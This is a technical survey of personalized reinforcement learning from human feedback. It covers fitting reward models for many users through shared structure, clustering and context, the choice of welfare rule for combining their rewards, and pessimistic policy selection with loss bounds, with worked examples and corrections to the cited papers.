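4. With enough comparisons, sample covariances are within 10% of their population values for all pairs of summaries in the family at once.

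The result depends most on the third assumption, which says that agreement on average implies agreement everywhere, including on responses that the comparisons rarely contained. Park and colleagues can prove it for linear summaries when the features vary in every direction. The assumption is strong for neural networks, because two networks can agree closely on the training data and differ elsewhere.

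Under these assumptions, the mean squared error in a user's predicted reward gaps is of order

(k log(𝒩/δ)/N + k + log(N/δ)) / n

before constants. Inserting the linear value of log 𝒩 turns the first term into k² + dk²/N, times a logarithm, which is nearly the result of Zhong and colleagues. The constants are less favourable. For the BTL model, the first term carries a factor of 1/γ⁴, whereas a separate fit carries 1/γ². (The paper's text equates one of its constants with γ, although its definition makes it 1/γ.) If rewards can differ by at most 2, the additional factor is about 91. Taken at face value, it would raise k² from 100 to 9,100 in the example with 4,096 features, and the bound for sharing would never be the smaller one.

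#### The confidence set

Each candidate in the confidence set is a list of N reward functions built on a single summary, and it must meet the previous section's limit on prediction error for every user at once. Algorithm 4, which aggregates rewards, uses the same set and changes only the objective.

Zhong and colleagues instead give each user a separate ellipsoid, whose weights need not lie in the shared subspace. At the same radius, the joint set is less pessimistic because it excludes combinations of rewards that no single summary could produce, but the search for the least favourable rewards must then handle all users together. Both radii contain an unspecified constant, so anyone running either procedure must choose the size of the set another way.

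#### Adding a new user

Algorithm 2 handles users who arrive after the summary has been learned. It freezes the summary and fits only the new user's k weights, and the resulting bound has the same form, with log(1/δ) in place of log(N/δ). The guarantee may not cover users with few comparisons, because it still uses the fourth assumption, which Park and colleagues estimate requires on the order of d comparisons for linear summaries, up to logarithms.

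### Grouping users into clusters

Another way to share data is to give similar users the same weights. In Algorithm 3, Park and colleagues keep the learned summary and look for K weight vectors w_1, …, w_K that maximise

∑_i max_c ∑_j log P(user i's choice in comparison j, under weights w_c)

Each user joins the cluster whose weights make their recorded choices most probable, and the algorithm then trains one policy per cluster.

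The choice of how many clusters to use involves a trade-off between bias and variance. In the three-response example, a single cluster hides the disagreement, as pooling does, and two clusters eliminate this bias. But each additional cluster adds k weights to estimate, which makes the fit more sensitive to noise. The paper measures the bias by label discrepancy, which is the largest difference, over all reward functions in the class, between the average log-probability of one user's choices and that of the whole cluster's choices.

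The bound on the average user's loss is the fourth root of a sum. Apart from the error in the summary, the main terms in the sum are kK log(n/k)/n for variance and the square of the average discrepancy for bias. Because of the fourth root, halving the part of the loss due to variance takes about 16 times as many comparisons, compared with four times as many for the other bounds. The variance term also does not shrink as more users join, because the proof has to hold for every possible assignment of users to clusters. The bound therefore does not reflect the better estimate one would expect from a cluster of 1,000 people than from a cluster of 10.

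Under these bounds, clustering has no statistical advantage over giving each user their own k weights, but in practice it lets a developer train K policies instead of N. The algorithm also omits pessimism, because a confidence set would have to allow for every way of dividing up the users. The guarantee therefore assumes that the data cover all policies well.

### Approximate sharing and user contexts

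Both 2024 papers assume that a shared structure describes every user exactly and that the data contain enough comparisons from each user. Two later models each relax one of these assumptions. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, let the shared structure be approximate. Lee, Sun and Liu (2024; published in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* in 2026), in *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, predict a person's tastes from known facts about them.

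| Method | Assumption about users | Leading terms of the squared bound |
|---|---|---|
| Separate fits | None | d/n |
| Zhong and colleagues | All weights lie in one k-dimensional subspace | (k² + dk² log d/N)/n |
| Park and colleagues | All rewards use one k-number summary, possibly nonlinear | (k log 𝒩/N + k)/n |
| Liu and colleagues | Changes to the model lie near k shared directions | (k(d₁ + Nd₂)/(νN) + kd₂)/n, plus misfit |
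| Lee and colleagues | Known user data determine the weights through a rank-k matrix | (d_x + d)k/T |

The table omits constants and most logarithms. The last two rows come from bounds on the loss of the final policy, and their symbols are explained below.

#### Shared low-rank adaptation

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a common way to fine-tune large models efficiently. It freezes a pretrained weight matrix and adds the product of two thin matrices. Liu and colleagues build user i's reward model by adding PW_i to a d₁ × d₂ weight matrix. All users share the d₁ × k matrix P, and each user has their own k × d₂ matrix W_i. The reward can be any sufficiently smooth function of the weights.

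The true changes need not have this form. Σ_tail measures how much the shared directions miss. It is the sum of the squared singular values, beyond the first k, of the matrix whose columns are the users' true changes. This misfit adds a term of order (Σ_tail/N)^(1/4) to the average loss, and more comparisons do not reduce it. If Σ_tail/N is 0.01, its fourth root is about 0.32. The bound for an individual has a further term for that person's own misfit, so it allows a larger loss for people with unusual tastes. The radius of the confidence set depends on the same quantities, which nobody can observe.

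How much sharing saves depends on the shape of the weight matrix. For a single 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, with k = 10 and 1,000 users, fitting separate LoRA modules involves about 82 million numbers and sharing P reduces this to 41 million. Each user still has 40,960 numbers of their own. The large savings of the linear models come from the case d₂ = 1, where a user has only k. (The paper's remark on sample complexity divides by ε, but its own bound on the loss implies ε².)

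Liu and colleagues also interpret ν differently. They define it much as above, as the square of the k-th singular value divided by N, but treat a large value as a sign that users are similar. The two readings are partly compatible. If the total size of the changes is limited, a large ν means that users vary mostly along k common directions. If each user has only a vector of weights, identical users still give ν = 0 for any k above 1. With matrices, one user's change can have rank k by itself, so ν can be above 0 even when users are identical.

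#### Predicting tastes from context

Lee and colleagues describe each person by a context vector x of d_x numbers, such as age, education and survey answers. The reward is

r(x, s, a) = xᵀΘφ(s, a)

where the d_x × d matrix Θ has rank k. A person's reward parameters are thus Θᵀx, with no weights fitted to that person individually. All T comparisons in the dataset help to estimate Θ, and each may come from a different person. This is the only one of these models that can use people who answer a single question. With d = 4,096, d_x = 50 and k = 5, it has about 20,700 free parameters, against 204,800 without the limit on rank.

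The method estimates Θ in two stages, using separate parts of the data. The first stage estimates Θ by gradient descent on two thin factors and uses the singular vectors of that estimate as new coordinates for contexts and features. In these coordinates, the entries of Θ that lie outside both estimated subspaces are products of two small errors, so the second stage sets them to zero. It then refits the remaining (d_x + d)k − k² numbers on the rest of the data, which is again a convex problem.

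The first stage needs a starting point close to the true Θ. Fitting Θ without a rank limit can provide one when the sample is large, but this requires estimating all d_x·d entries, which the low-rank model was meant to avoid. The informal error bound for this stage shows the dimensions only inside a logarithm, but its constant must also depend on them, because when features and contexts have bounded length, the smallest eigenvalue of their covariance matrix falls as the dimensions grow.

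The model of Zhong and colleagues is a special case in which x has N entries and marks which user is answering. With T = Nn, the leading term becomes (k + dk/N)/n, which matches their average-user error apart from the logarithm. The factor of k² does not appear because this bound applies to the average over users, not to each user individually.

Contexts also help when the people who provide comparisons differ from those who will use the system. Lee and colleagues give the example of college students labelling data for a model meant for preschool children. If the distribution of contexts among the eventual users is known, one can choose a single policy that maximises their average reward, even if the policy never sees anyone's context. This works only to the extent that context determines preferences. Two people with the same age, education and survey answers receive identical reward parameters,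 even if one wants a three-line answer and the other wants every step. An aggregation rule applied to those rewards cannot account for their disagreement.

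## Choosing the rule that combines the rewards

Once each user has a fitted reward function, someone has to decide how much one user's gain should count against another's loss. Users' comparisons don't determine the answer. Fitting one reward function to the pooled data also weighs users against each other, but by a rule that nobody chose. Park and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues each propose a family of rules with one adjustable number that sets how much priority worse-off users get.

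### Two families of rules

Park and colleagues combine the users' rewards for a response with an exponential rule:

Agg_α(r_1, …, r_N) = (1/α) log( (1/N) ∑_i exp(α r_i) )

At α = 0 the rule is the average, which is the formula's limit as α approaches 0. (This α is a single number, unrelated to the users' weight vectors α_i in the previous section.) As α falls towards −∞ the result approaches the lowest reward, and as α rises towards ∞ it approaches the highest. For two users with rewards 0 and 2, the result is 1 at α = 0, 0.57 at α = −1 and 0.14 at α = −5.

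Zhong and colleagues use a power mean, which they apply to each user's average reward over all prompts, v_i = V_i(π):

W_p(v_1, …, v_N) = ( (1/N) ∑_i v_i^p )^(1/p), with p ≤ 1

They write α for p. At p = 1 the formula gives the plain average, or utilitarian welfare. At p = 0 they use the formula's limit, the geometric mean, and call it Nash welfare; maximising it is the same as maximising the product of the users' values. As p falls towards −∞, the result approaches the lowest value, which they call egalitarian welfare. If two users have values 1 and 4, utilitarian welfare is 2.5, Nash welfare is 2 and egalitarian welfare is 1. All values must be positive, since the product of two negative values would count as a good score.

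Both families contain the average and the lowest reward. Between these two, the exponential rule measures inequality by the differences between users' rewards, so 10 and 12 are as unequal as 0 and 2. The power rule uses ratios instead, so 10 and 40 are as unequal as 1 and 4. The exponential rule is the logarithm of a power mean of the numbers exp(r_i), with p = α.

### What the axioms require

Park and colleagues justify their family by six axioms from the theory of social choice:

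- **Monotonicity:** raising one user's reward and lowering nobody's makes an outcome better.
- **Symmetry:** it makes no difference which user has which reward.
- **Continuity:** small changes in rewards do not cause abrupt changes in the ranking.
- **Independence of unconcerned agents:** a user who gets the same reward from two responses has no influence on which of them ranks higher.
- **The Pigou-Dalton transfer principle:** narrowing the gap between two users makes an outcome better, if their total and everyone else's rewards stay the same.
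- **Translation independence:** adding the same constant to everybody's rewards leaves the ranking unchanged.

Zhong and colleagues replace the last axiom with scale independence, which requires the ranking to stay the same when everyone's rewards are multiplied by the same positive number. According to Park and colleagues, each set of six axioms rules out everything except the corresponding family, up to transformations that preserve the ranking.

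Most of these axioms are easy to check. For a given α, the exponential rule ranks responses by the sum of exp(α r_i)/α over users. Each user contributes a separate term, so an unconcerned user's term cancels in a comparison of two responses. Adding c to every reward multiplies every sum by exp(αc), which leaves the ranking unchanged.

The transfer principle holds for only part of the family. Rewards of (0, 2) and (1, 1) have the same total. At α = −1 the unequal pair scores 0.57 and the equal pair 1, as the principle requires. At α = 1 the unequal pair scores 1.43 and the equal pair still scores 1, which violates the principle. At α = 0 the rule is the average and the pairs tie, so it satisfies only a weak version of the principle, in which an equalising transfer never lowers the score. Park and colleagues present the family for every α, but only negative values satisfy all six axioms as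 they state them. In the power family, the limit p ≤ 1 prevents the unequal pair from scoring higher.

The lowest-reward rule is a limit of both families, but it violates three of the axioms. It violates monotonicity because it ranks (0, 5) and (0, 3) equally, although the second user is better off under (0, 5). If the first user's reward were 10 in both cases, the rule would rank (10, 5) above (10, 3), so the ranking depends on the reward of a user who is equally well off under either option. The rule also ranks (0, 2, 2) and (0, 1, 3) equally, so like the average it satisfies only the weak version of the transfer principle. Breaking ties by the next-lowest reward, and so on, satisfies all three axioms but violates continuity.

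The appendix in which Park and colleagues define the axioms contains two errors. The formula for the transfer principle holds the difference between two users' rewards constant, when it should hold their sum constant. The definition of translation independence allows a different constant for each user, but the exponential rule satisfies this axiom only when the constant is the same for every user.

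### The zero point can decide the winner

The second mistake matters because comparisons don't determine the zero point of each user's rewards, so each user's rewards can be shifted by a different constant. The table shows two responses under the exponential rule with α = −1, before and after adding 3 to all of user 2's rewards.

| Response | User 1 | User 2 | Score at α = −1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
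| A | 0 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.5 |
| B | 1 | −0.5 | −0.01 | 0.25 |
| A, after the shift | 0 | 4 | 0.67 | 2 |
| B, after the shift | 1 | 2.5 | 1.49 | 1.75 |

User 2 picks A over B 82% of the time both before and after the shift, so no dataset can distinguish the two cases, but the shift changes the winner from A to B. In both cases, switching from A to B raises user 1's reward by 1 and lowers user 2's by 1.5. Before the shift, this loss leaves user 2 with the lowest reward in the table, so a negative α gives the loss a large weight. After the shift, user 1 has a lower reward than user 2 under either response, so user 1's gain outweighs user 2's loss.

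d’Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, classify rules by the changes in measurement that leave their rankings intact. A rule may be immune to a common change of origin, where everybody's zero point moves by the same amount, or also to individual changes of origin. Comparisons between responses justify only the second kind of rule. Zhong and colleagues note that the average is the only member of the power family that is immune to individual changes, and the same is true of the exponential family.

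Any other rule needs a convention for setting the zero point of each user's rewards. Zhong and colleagues use a fixed offset C₀, whose size can affect the result. For example, Nash welfare multiplies the users' rewards after adding C₀ to each. If one response gives two users rewards of (0.4, 0.4) and another gives them (0, 1), the products are 0.81 and 0.75 when C₀ = 0.5, so the rule picks the equal response. When C₀ = 1, the products are 1.96 and 2, so it picks the unequal one.

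Their theory also requires C₀ to exceed BL, the largest size the linear part of a reward can have. In the earlier calculation with 4,096 features, a typical reward gap of 1 required BL to be at least 32. With C₀ = 33, Nash welfare treats a reward of 0 for one user and 1 for another as equivalent to 0.496 for each, compared with 0.5 under the average. An offset large enough to meet this requirement therefore makes Nash welfare nearly the same as the plain average. It also does not correct individual zero points, which still depend on where the features have their origin.

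Another convention is to subtract each user's reward for a reference response, such as the starting model's answer, from all of that user's rewards. This cancels any constant added to one user's rewards, but at negative α the rule favours the reference because it gives losses more weight than gains. If A is the reference in the table's example, A scores 0 and B scores −0.89. If B is the reference, B scores 0 and A scores −0.39. Park and colleagues' aggregation algorithm also subtracts a reference term, but only after combining the rewards. This cancels a constant added to every user's rewards but not one added to a single user's.

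Nash bargaining multiplies the users' gains over a fallback level:

∏_i (u_i − u_i⁰), where every user must gain something

Adding a constant to a user's rewards shifts the fallback by the same amount, so the constant cancels when the fallback is subtracted. Park and colleagues describe a version in which the fallback is each user's lowest reward, and suggest a similar adjustment to their own rule. Their printed formula divides by the lowest reward, but only subtraction removes the zero point. In the three-response example from the first section, the products are 0 for A, 1/4 for B and 0 for C, so B, the compromise, wins whatever constants are added to each user's rewards.

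This version depends on which responses are possible. Suppose a fourth response is worth −10 to the first half of users and 0 to the second. The first half's gains over their new worst case are 11 for A, 10.5 for B and 10 for C, while the second half's gains are still 0, 1/2 and 1. The products become 0, 5.25 and 10, so C wins, and the first half lose their compromise because of a response that no sensible policy would give. For a language model, the worst possible response is also likely to be missing from the data, so its estimated reward is unreliable. Using the starting model's value as the fallback avoids relying on the worst response, provided that some policy improves on the starting model for every user.

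The plain average needs no convention for zero points, but it gives no priority to worse-off users. That lack of priority motivated the alternatives in both families.

### Differences of scale

The average still depends on how large each user's rewards are. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) points out that doubling one user's rewards can change which policy has the highest total, even though that user's favourite policy stays the same.

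In the BTL model, users whose answers are more consistent have larger reward gaps. Suppose user 1 picks A over B 73% of the time and user 2 picks B over A 88% of the time. The fitted reward gaps are 1 in favor of A and 2 in favor of B, so averaging the rewards selects B. We cannot tell from the comparisons whether user 2 cares more or just read more carefully.

Zhong and colleagues recommend Nash welfare partly because it avoids this problem. Multiplying one user's values by a constant multiplies every product by that constant, so the ranking stays the same. But the offset C₀ removes most of this protection, because a more consistent user has larger weights θ_i, which scale up the linear part of the reward but not C₀. With C₀ = 3 and the table's values before the shift, the products are 3 × 4 = 12 for A and 4 × 2.5 = 10 for B, so A wins. If user 1's weights double, A's product is still 12,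 but B's rises to 5 × 2.5 = 12.5 and B wins.

Giving each user's worst policy a value of 0 and their best a value of 1 removes differences in both zero point and scale. Alamdari and colleagues describe this normalisation, and d'Aspremont and Gevers call the rule that adds up the results relative utilitarianism. Under this rule, a user who barely cares which policy is chosen counts as much as one who cares a great deal. With a single prompt and two responses, each user's favourite gets 1 and the other gets 0, so the rule reduces to a majority vote. Like Nash bargaining, it depends on estimates for extreme policies.

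Alamdari and colleagues prefer rules that use only each user's ranking of policies. In their version of the Borda count, a policy's score from one user is the fraction of all possible policies that the user ranks below it, and the policy with the highest total wins. Changing the zero point or scale of a user's rewards doesn't affect these scores. However, they assume that the users' reward functions are already known, and they prove that several of the voting rules they study are computationally hard. Another option, discussed in the section on misreporting, is to take medians across users.

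The table summarises which changes can alter each rule's ranking, when one applies the rule to the rewards directly and adds no offset.

| Rule | Same constant added for everyone | Constant added for one user | Everyone's rewards multiplied | One user's rewards multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | No effect | No effect | No effect | Can alter it |
| Lowest reward | No effect | Can alter it | No effect | Can alter it |
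| Exponential, finite α < 0 | No effect | Can alter it | Can alter it | Can alter it |
| Nash welfare | Can alter it | Can alter it | No effect | No effect |
| Nash bargaining | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Relative utilitarianism | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |

Under the exponential rule, even doubling every reward can change the ranking, because it has the same effect as doubling α. A choice such as α = −1 is therefore meaningful only relative to the noise in people's answers, which sets the unit of reward in the BTL model.

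### How much the choice of exponent matters

In *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) warn that a small change in p can lead to a very different policy. They compute a small set of policies, called a portfolio, so that decision-makers don't have to choose p in advance. For every p ≤ 1, at least one policy in the portfolio reaches a chosen fraction f of the highest possible score. The portfolio's size is of order log κ / log(1/f), where κ is the ratio of the highest possible reward to the lowest. In a public health example with f = 0.6, three policies were enough, and staff could compare their effects on people of different ages and levels of education.

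This guarantee also depends on the zero point. It is a percentage of the best score, which is informative only if zero means something to the users. Suppose every reward lies between -1 and 1. Adding 33 to each reward puts them all between 32 and 34, so any policy reaches at least 94% of the highest score for every p, and a portfolio with f = 0.9 could consist of one arbitrary policy.

In practice the choice of rule may also have less effect than the theory suggests. In an experiment in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), a model selected candidate texts for groups of people by applying one of three welfare functions to the members' predicted ratings. The participants then rated the candidates. The candidate selected under each function should have scored highest on that function, but none showed this advantage. The predicted ratings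 may have been inaccurate, or the candidates may have been too similar for the choice of function to matter.

### Combining rewards for each response or on average

Applying the rule to each response, as Park and colleagues do, can select a different policy than applying it to each user's average reward, as Zhong and colleagues do. Suppose two prompts are equally likely and have the same three kinds of response available.

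| Response | User 1 | User 2 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Applying the lowest-reward rule to each response makes C the winner on both prompts. When the rule is applied to the users' average rewards instead, the best deterministic policy answers A to one prompt and B to the other. This gives each user 0.5 on average, which is more than either would get from always answering C. Aggregating the rewards for each response can therefore select a policy that is worse on average for every user. This cannot happen when the rule is applied to the users' averages, because raising every user's average raises the score.

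Kim and colleagues describe both orders as established methods in reinforcement learning with several objectives. They recommend the aggregated reward when the result of a single run matters most, and aggregation of values when the policy runs many times and rewards accumulate. Someone who uses a model every day will see good and bad answers balance out. But fairness on average doesn't help a person who asks one important question and gets the response worth 0.

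Welfare economists have debated the same issue in terms of risk. d'Aspremont and Gevers discuss an example from Peter Diamond that compares three ways to distribute benefits between two users when a fair coin is tossed. Under the first option, user 1 gets one unit of benefit whether the coin lands heads or tails. Under the second, user 1 gets the unit on heads and user 2 gets it on tails. Under the third, both users get a unit on tails and neither gets anything on heads. The table applies the lowest-reward rule in both orders.

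| Option | Rule applied to each outcome | Rule applied to users' averages | Mean of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always user 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One user, by coin toss | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Both or neither | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

According to d'Aspremont and Gevers, many people prefer the third option to the second and the second to the first. Applying the rule to each outcome ignores the fairness of the coin toss, and applying it to the averages ignores the inequality that follows the toss. Taking the mean of the two scores, a method they attribute to Ben-Porath and colleagues, gives this ranking.

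With the plain average, the order makes no difference. The economist John Harsanyi proved that a social ranking must follow a weighted sum of the users' utilities if two conditions hold. Each user and society must rank risky options by expected utility, and society must be indifferent between two options whenever every user is. The weights are equal if the social ranking treats users symmetrically. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) uses this theorem to justify averaging rewards in RLHF.

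The lowest-reward rule breaks one of Harsanyi's conditions whether it aggregates rewards or values. In the coin example, aggregating rewards ranks the third option above the second, even though both users expect 0.5 from each and so are indifferent between them. Aggregating values preserves that indifference but violates expected utility, because it ranks "always user 1" and "always user 2" equally yet ranks a coin toss between them above either one.

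Harsanyi's theorem is a weaker argument for averaging fitted rewards than it first appears. As d'Aspremont and Gevers point out, it does not determine which scales make different people's utilities comparable. Harsanyi's utilities also represent people's attitudes to risk, whereas the BTL model derives the size of a reward from the noise in choices between two known responses, so the fitted rewards need not match those utilities.

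### When two formulas with the same ranking select different policies

Park and colleagues also give a version of their rule without the logarithm:

Agg′_α(r_1, …, r_N) = (1/(Nα)) ∑_i (exp(α r_i) − 1) = (exp(α Agg_α) − 1)/α

This is an increasing function of Agg_α, so both formulas rank any set of responses in the same order. Park and colleagues conclude that the two formulas have the same optimal policy. This is correct if the rewards are known and the policy is free to give the highest-ranked response to each prompt.

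The two formulas can disagree when a policy has to trade reward on one prompt for reward on another. For example, a small model might have to use the same style for two equally likely prompts. Style X gives every user a reward of 0 on the first prompt and 3 on the second, while style Y gives every user 1 on both. At α = −1, the formula with the logarithm gives X an average of 1.5 and Y an average of 1. The formula without it gives X 0.475 and Y 0.632, so it selects Y even though every user gets a higher average reward from X. The logarithm prevents this kind of error because when a response gives every user the same reward, Agg_α equals that reward.

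The two also lead to different policies when training penalizes straying from the starting model. *The Sign Estimator* notes that reward functions with the same ranking lead to the same policies without such a penalty, but usually not with one. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give two responses, whose rewards from two users are (1, 1) and (0, 2), and the penalty has strength 1. The best policy then gives each response with probability proportional to the exponential of its score. At α = −1, it gives the response with equal rewards 61% of the time with the logarithm and 55% without it.

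A pessimistic method can also choose different policies under the two formulas, because it compares policies by their average over prompts under the least favourable rewards. Suboptimality has different units under each formula, so a bound of ε under one does not imply the same bound under the other.

### Pooling probabilities instead of rewards

Park and colleagues consider a different kind of feedback, in which users assign a probability to each of K answers to show how much they like it. Let P_i(a) be the probability that user i gives to answer a. The pooled probability of a is proportional to

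( ∑_i P_i(a)^α )^(1/α)

At α = 1 the pooled probability is the average of the users' probabilities, and at α = 0 it is their geometric mean. For each question, the algorithm draws one preferred answer from the pooled probabilities and trains the policy on it, so it doesn't need a reward model.

Their Theorem 4.3 connects this method with the exponential rule. It assumes the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the BTL model to more than two answers:

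P_i(a) = exp(r_i(a)) / Z_i, where Z_i is the sum of exp(r_i(a′)) over all K answers

Inserting this into the pooling formula gives

( ∑_i exp(α r_i(a)) / Z_i^α )^(1/α)

If Z_i is the same for every user, it cancels when we scale the pooled probabilities to add up to 1. The pooled probability of a is then proportional to exp(Agg_α(r_1(a), …, r_N(a))), so pooling the users' probabilities gives the same result as aggregating their rewards first and computing choice probabilities from the aggregated reward.

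The theorem assumes only that all users' rewards have a common lower bound, which does not make the Z_i equal. Suppose user 1 has rewards of 1 and 0 for two answers, and user 2 has 0 and 3. The lowest reward is 0 for both users, but Z_1 is 3.7 and Z_2 is 21.1. At α = 1, the average of their probabilities for the second answer is 61%, while the aggregated reward gives it 85%. The theorem needs the stronger assumption that the users' zero points are set so that all the Z_i are equal. Only the α = 0 case needs no assumption, because each Z_i then multiplies the pooled score of every answer by the same factor.

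One can also read the result as a convention for setting the zero point of each user's rewards, because pooling probabilities is the same as shifting those rewards, separately for each prompt, until Z_i = 1. In the earlier example, where A has rewards (0, 1) and B has (1, −0.5), pooling at α = −1 gives A 58% and B 42%. Adding 3 to both of user 2's rewards leaves these percentages unchanged because it does not change user 2's probabilities.

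But this convention depends on which answers are on the list. If we add a third answer worth 3 to user 1 and −10 to user 2, B now beats A by 64% to 36%, even though the new answer's pooled probability is close to zero. User 1 gives most of their probability to the new answer, which leaves little for A and B. At α = −1 the rule gives the most weight to low probabilities, so user 1's preference for B outweighs user 2's preference for A.

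## Computing the policy and bounding its loss

The remaining task is to choose a policy using the fitted reward function for each user, the confidence set around the fits and the rule for combining rewards. When the dataset is fixed, the greedy policy, which has the highest estimated aggregate value, can be bad no matter how many comparisons the dataset contains.

### Why the highest estimate can be a bad choice

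Zhu and colleagues construct a dataset with one user, one prompt and four responses, and prove that the greedy policy computed from it has an expected loss of at least 0.1 for every n above 1. They also prove that a pessimistic policy computed from the same data has a loss of at most a constant times log(1/δ)/√n, with probability at least 1 − δ.

The four responses from the section on estimation show how this can happen. A is brief, C is detailed, B is half of each and D is neither. Suppose the user's true weights are 0.5 for brevity and −1 for detail, so that A is the best response, with a reward of 0.5, and C is the worst, with −1. The dataset compares A with D n − 1 times and C with D only once. The user has a 27% chance of picking C in that comparison. If they do, no other comparison provides evidence against a strong liking for detail, so the fit raises the weight on detail as far as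 the limit on the length of the weight vector allows, which is to about 1.94 if the limit is 2. The greedy policy then chooses C and loses 1.5. As n grows, the expected loss approaches 0.27 × 1.5 = 0.40, because all the additional comparisons are between A and D.

Maximising an estimate tends to select responses whose rewards are overestimated, and the largest overestimates occur where data are scarce. Pessimism counteracts this by judging each policy under the least favourable rewards in the confidence set. Write φ̄(π) for the average feature vector of the responses that policy π gives, and R for the radius of the set. For one user with linear rewards, the least favourable value is

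Ĵ(π) = ⟨θ̂, φ̄(π)⟩ − R·‖φ̄(π)‖_Σ⁻¹

The first part is the estimated value. The second is a penalty, which is large when the policy's value depends on directions that few comparisons tested. (The formula ignores the limit on the length of the weights, which can only make the least favourable value higher.)

In the example, the explicit 95% radius from the section on estimation is about 17.1/√n, and so is the penalty for A, since nearly every comparison tests brevity. The penalty for C is 17.1 for every n, which rules C out. D has no penalty because its features are all zero. The pessimistic policy therefore answers D until the penalty for A falls below 0.5, at about 1,170 comparisons, and A from then on.

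D has an advantage because of where the origin of the feature space lies. Zhu and colleagues account for this by subtracting a reference vector v from φ̄(π), so that the method scores each policy by its worst-case gain over the reference. If v is the feature vector of A, then A has a gain of exactly 0 and every other response might be worse, so the method answers A from the start. They remark that subtracting v does not change the induced policy, which is true of the greedy policy. But the example shows that it can change the pessimistic policy, which stays with the reference until there is enough data to establish that another response is better. As a rule of thumb, they suggest setting v to the most common feature vector in the data.

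### The two algorithms for many users

Algorithm 1 of Zhong and colleagues gives each user a separate ellipsoid around the jointly fitted weights and scores a policy by

Ĵ(π) = min W(V_1(π), …, V_N(π))

where the minimum is over all the weights in the users' ellipsoids and W is the welfare function. They present it for Nash welfare and then substitute the average and the lowest value. The algorithm returns the deterministic policy with the highest score.

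To compute the minimum, one can find a lower bound for each user from the formula above, add the offset C₀, and apply W to the N results. This works because welfare never rises when a user's value falls and the ellipsoids are separate, so the worst case lowers every user's value as far as that user's ellipsoid allows. In the following example, user 2 has answered far fewer questions than user 1.

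| Policy | Estimated values | Lower bounds | Nash welfare of estimates | Nash welfare of lower bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2.0 and 2.0 | 1.8 and 0.8 | 2.00 | 1.20 |
| Q | 1.6 and 1.8 | 1.4 and 1.4 | 1.70 | 1.40 |

The greedy choice is P and the pessimistic choice is Q. The lowest-value rule also switches from P to Q under pessimism. The users' estimates under P are equal, but user 2 counts as worse off under pessimism only because there is less data about them. A rule that favours the worst-off therefore also favours the users with the least data when it is combined with pessimism.

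Algorithm 4 of Park and colleagues works with the aggregated reward. It chooses the policy π that maximises

min over r in 𝓡 of { E_π[Agg_α(r_1, …, r_N)] − E_ref[Agg_α(r_1, …, r_N)] }

Here 𝓡 is the joint confidence set from the section on sharing data, and the second expectation is over a known reference distribution of responses, such as one of the two distributions that supplied the compared responses. This minimum cannot be computed separately for each user, because all the users' rewards depend on the same summary. The rule also applies to each response separately, so weights that lower a user's reward on one prompt may raise it on another. When α is negative, Agg_α is also a concave function of the rewards, so a solver minimising it can get stuck at a local minimum.

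### From reward errors to policy loss

The analysis of either algorithm starts by adding and subtracting the pessimistic values of the best policy π* and the learned policy π̂:

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)]

The middle bracket is at most zero because π̂ has the highest pessimistic value. The last bracket is at most zero whenever the confidence set contains the true rewards, since the minimum over a set cannot exceed the value at one of its members. This happens with probability at least 1 − δ. The loss is then no larger than J(π*) − Ĵ(π*), the amount by which pessimism undervalues the best policy. (For Algorithm 4, J and Ĵ both include the reference term, which cancels on the left.)

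For the greedy policy, the last bracket is the overestimate of that policy's value. Any policy might be the greedy one, so bounding its loss requires good data on all policies, whereas pessimism requires good data only on π*. The argument for pessimism also works with any other policy in place of π*, so if the data cover a decent policy well, the pessimistic policy will be at least nearly as good as that one.

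#### From users' errors to welfare errors

Let e_i be the difference between user i's true value for π* and the value under the least favourable weights. Zhong and colleagues bound the resulting error in welfare separately for each rule:

- The average changes by at most the mean of the |e_i|.
- The lowest value changes by at most the largest |e_i|.
- Nash welfare changes by at most the mean of the |e_i| times v_max/v_min, where all values lie between v_min and v_max.

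The bound for Nash welfare follows from the inequality between geometric and arithmetic means. It includes the factor v_max/v_min because a geometric mean is very sensitive to a value near zero. With offset C₀ and largest linear reward BL, this factor is at most (C₀ + BL)/(C₀ − BL). This upper limit is 3 when C₀ is twice BL, and 65 in the earlier example with C₀ = 33 and BL = 32. A larger offset reduces the factor but also makes Nash welfare more like the plain average.

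It remains to bound e_i. If θ̃_i are the least favourable weights, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

|e_i| = |⟨θ*_i − θ̃_i, φ̄(π*)⟩| ≤ ‖θ*_i − θ̃_i‖_Σᵢ · ‖φ̄(π*)‖_Σᵢ⁻¹ ≤ 2R·‖φ̄(π*)‖_Σᵢ⁻¹

The factor of 2 appears because the true and the least favourable weights both lie within R of the fit, possibly on opposite sides. Taking the worst user gives the coverage coefficient:

C* = max_i ‖φ̄(π*)‖_Σᵢ⁻¹

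The loss is therefore at most 2R·C* for the average and the lowest value, and v_max/v_min times as much for Nash welfare.

#### What the coverage coefficient measures

In the earlier example with 200 comparisons, Σ has entries 0.8 for brevity and 0.2 for detail. With that one user, C* is 1.12 if the best policy always answers A, 1.25 if it always answers B and 2.24 if it always answers C. If φ̄(π*) has a component that no comparison tested, C* is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. A developer cannot compute C* from the data, because it depends on the unknown best policy, but can compute the same quantity for any candidate policy. Since C* is a maximum over users, a single user whose comparisons don't cover the relevant responses makes it large for everyone.

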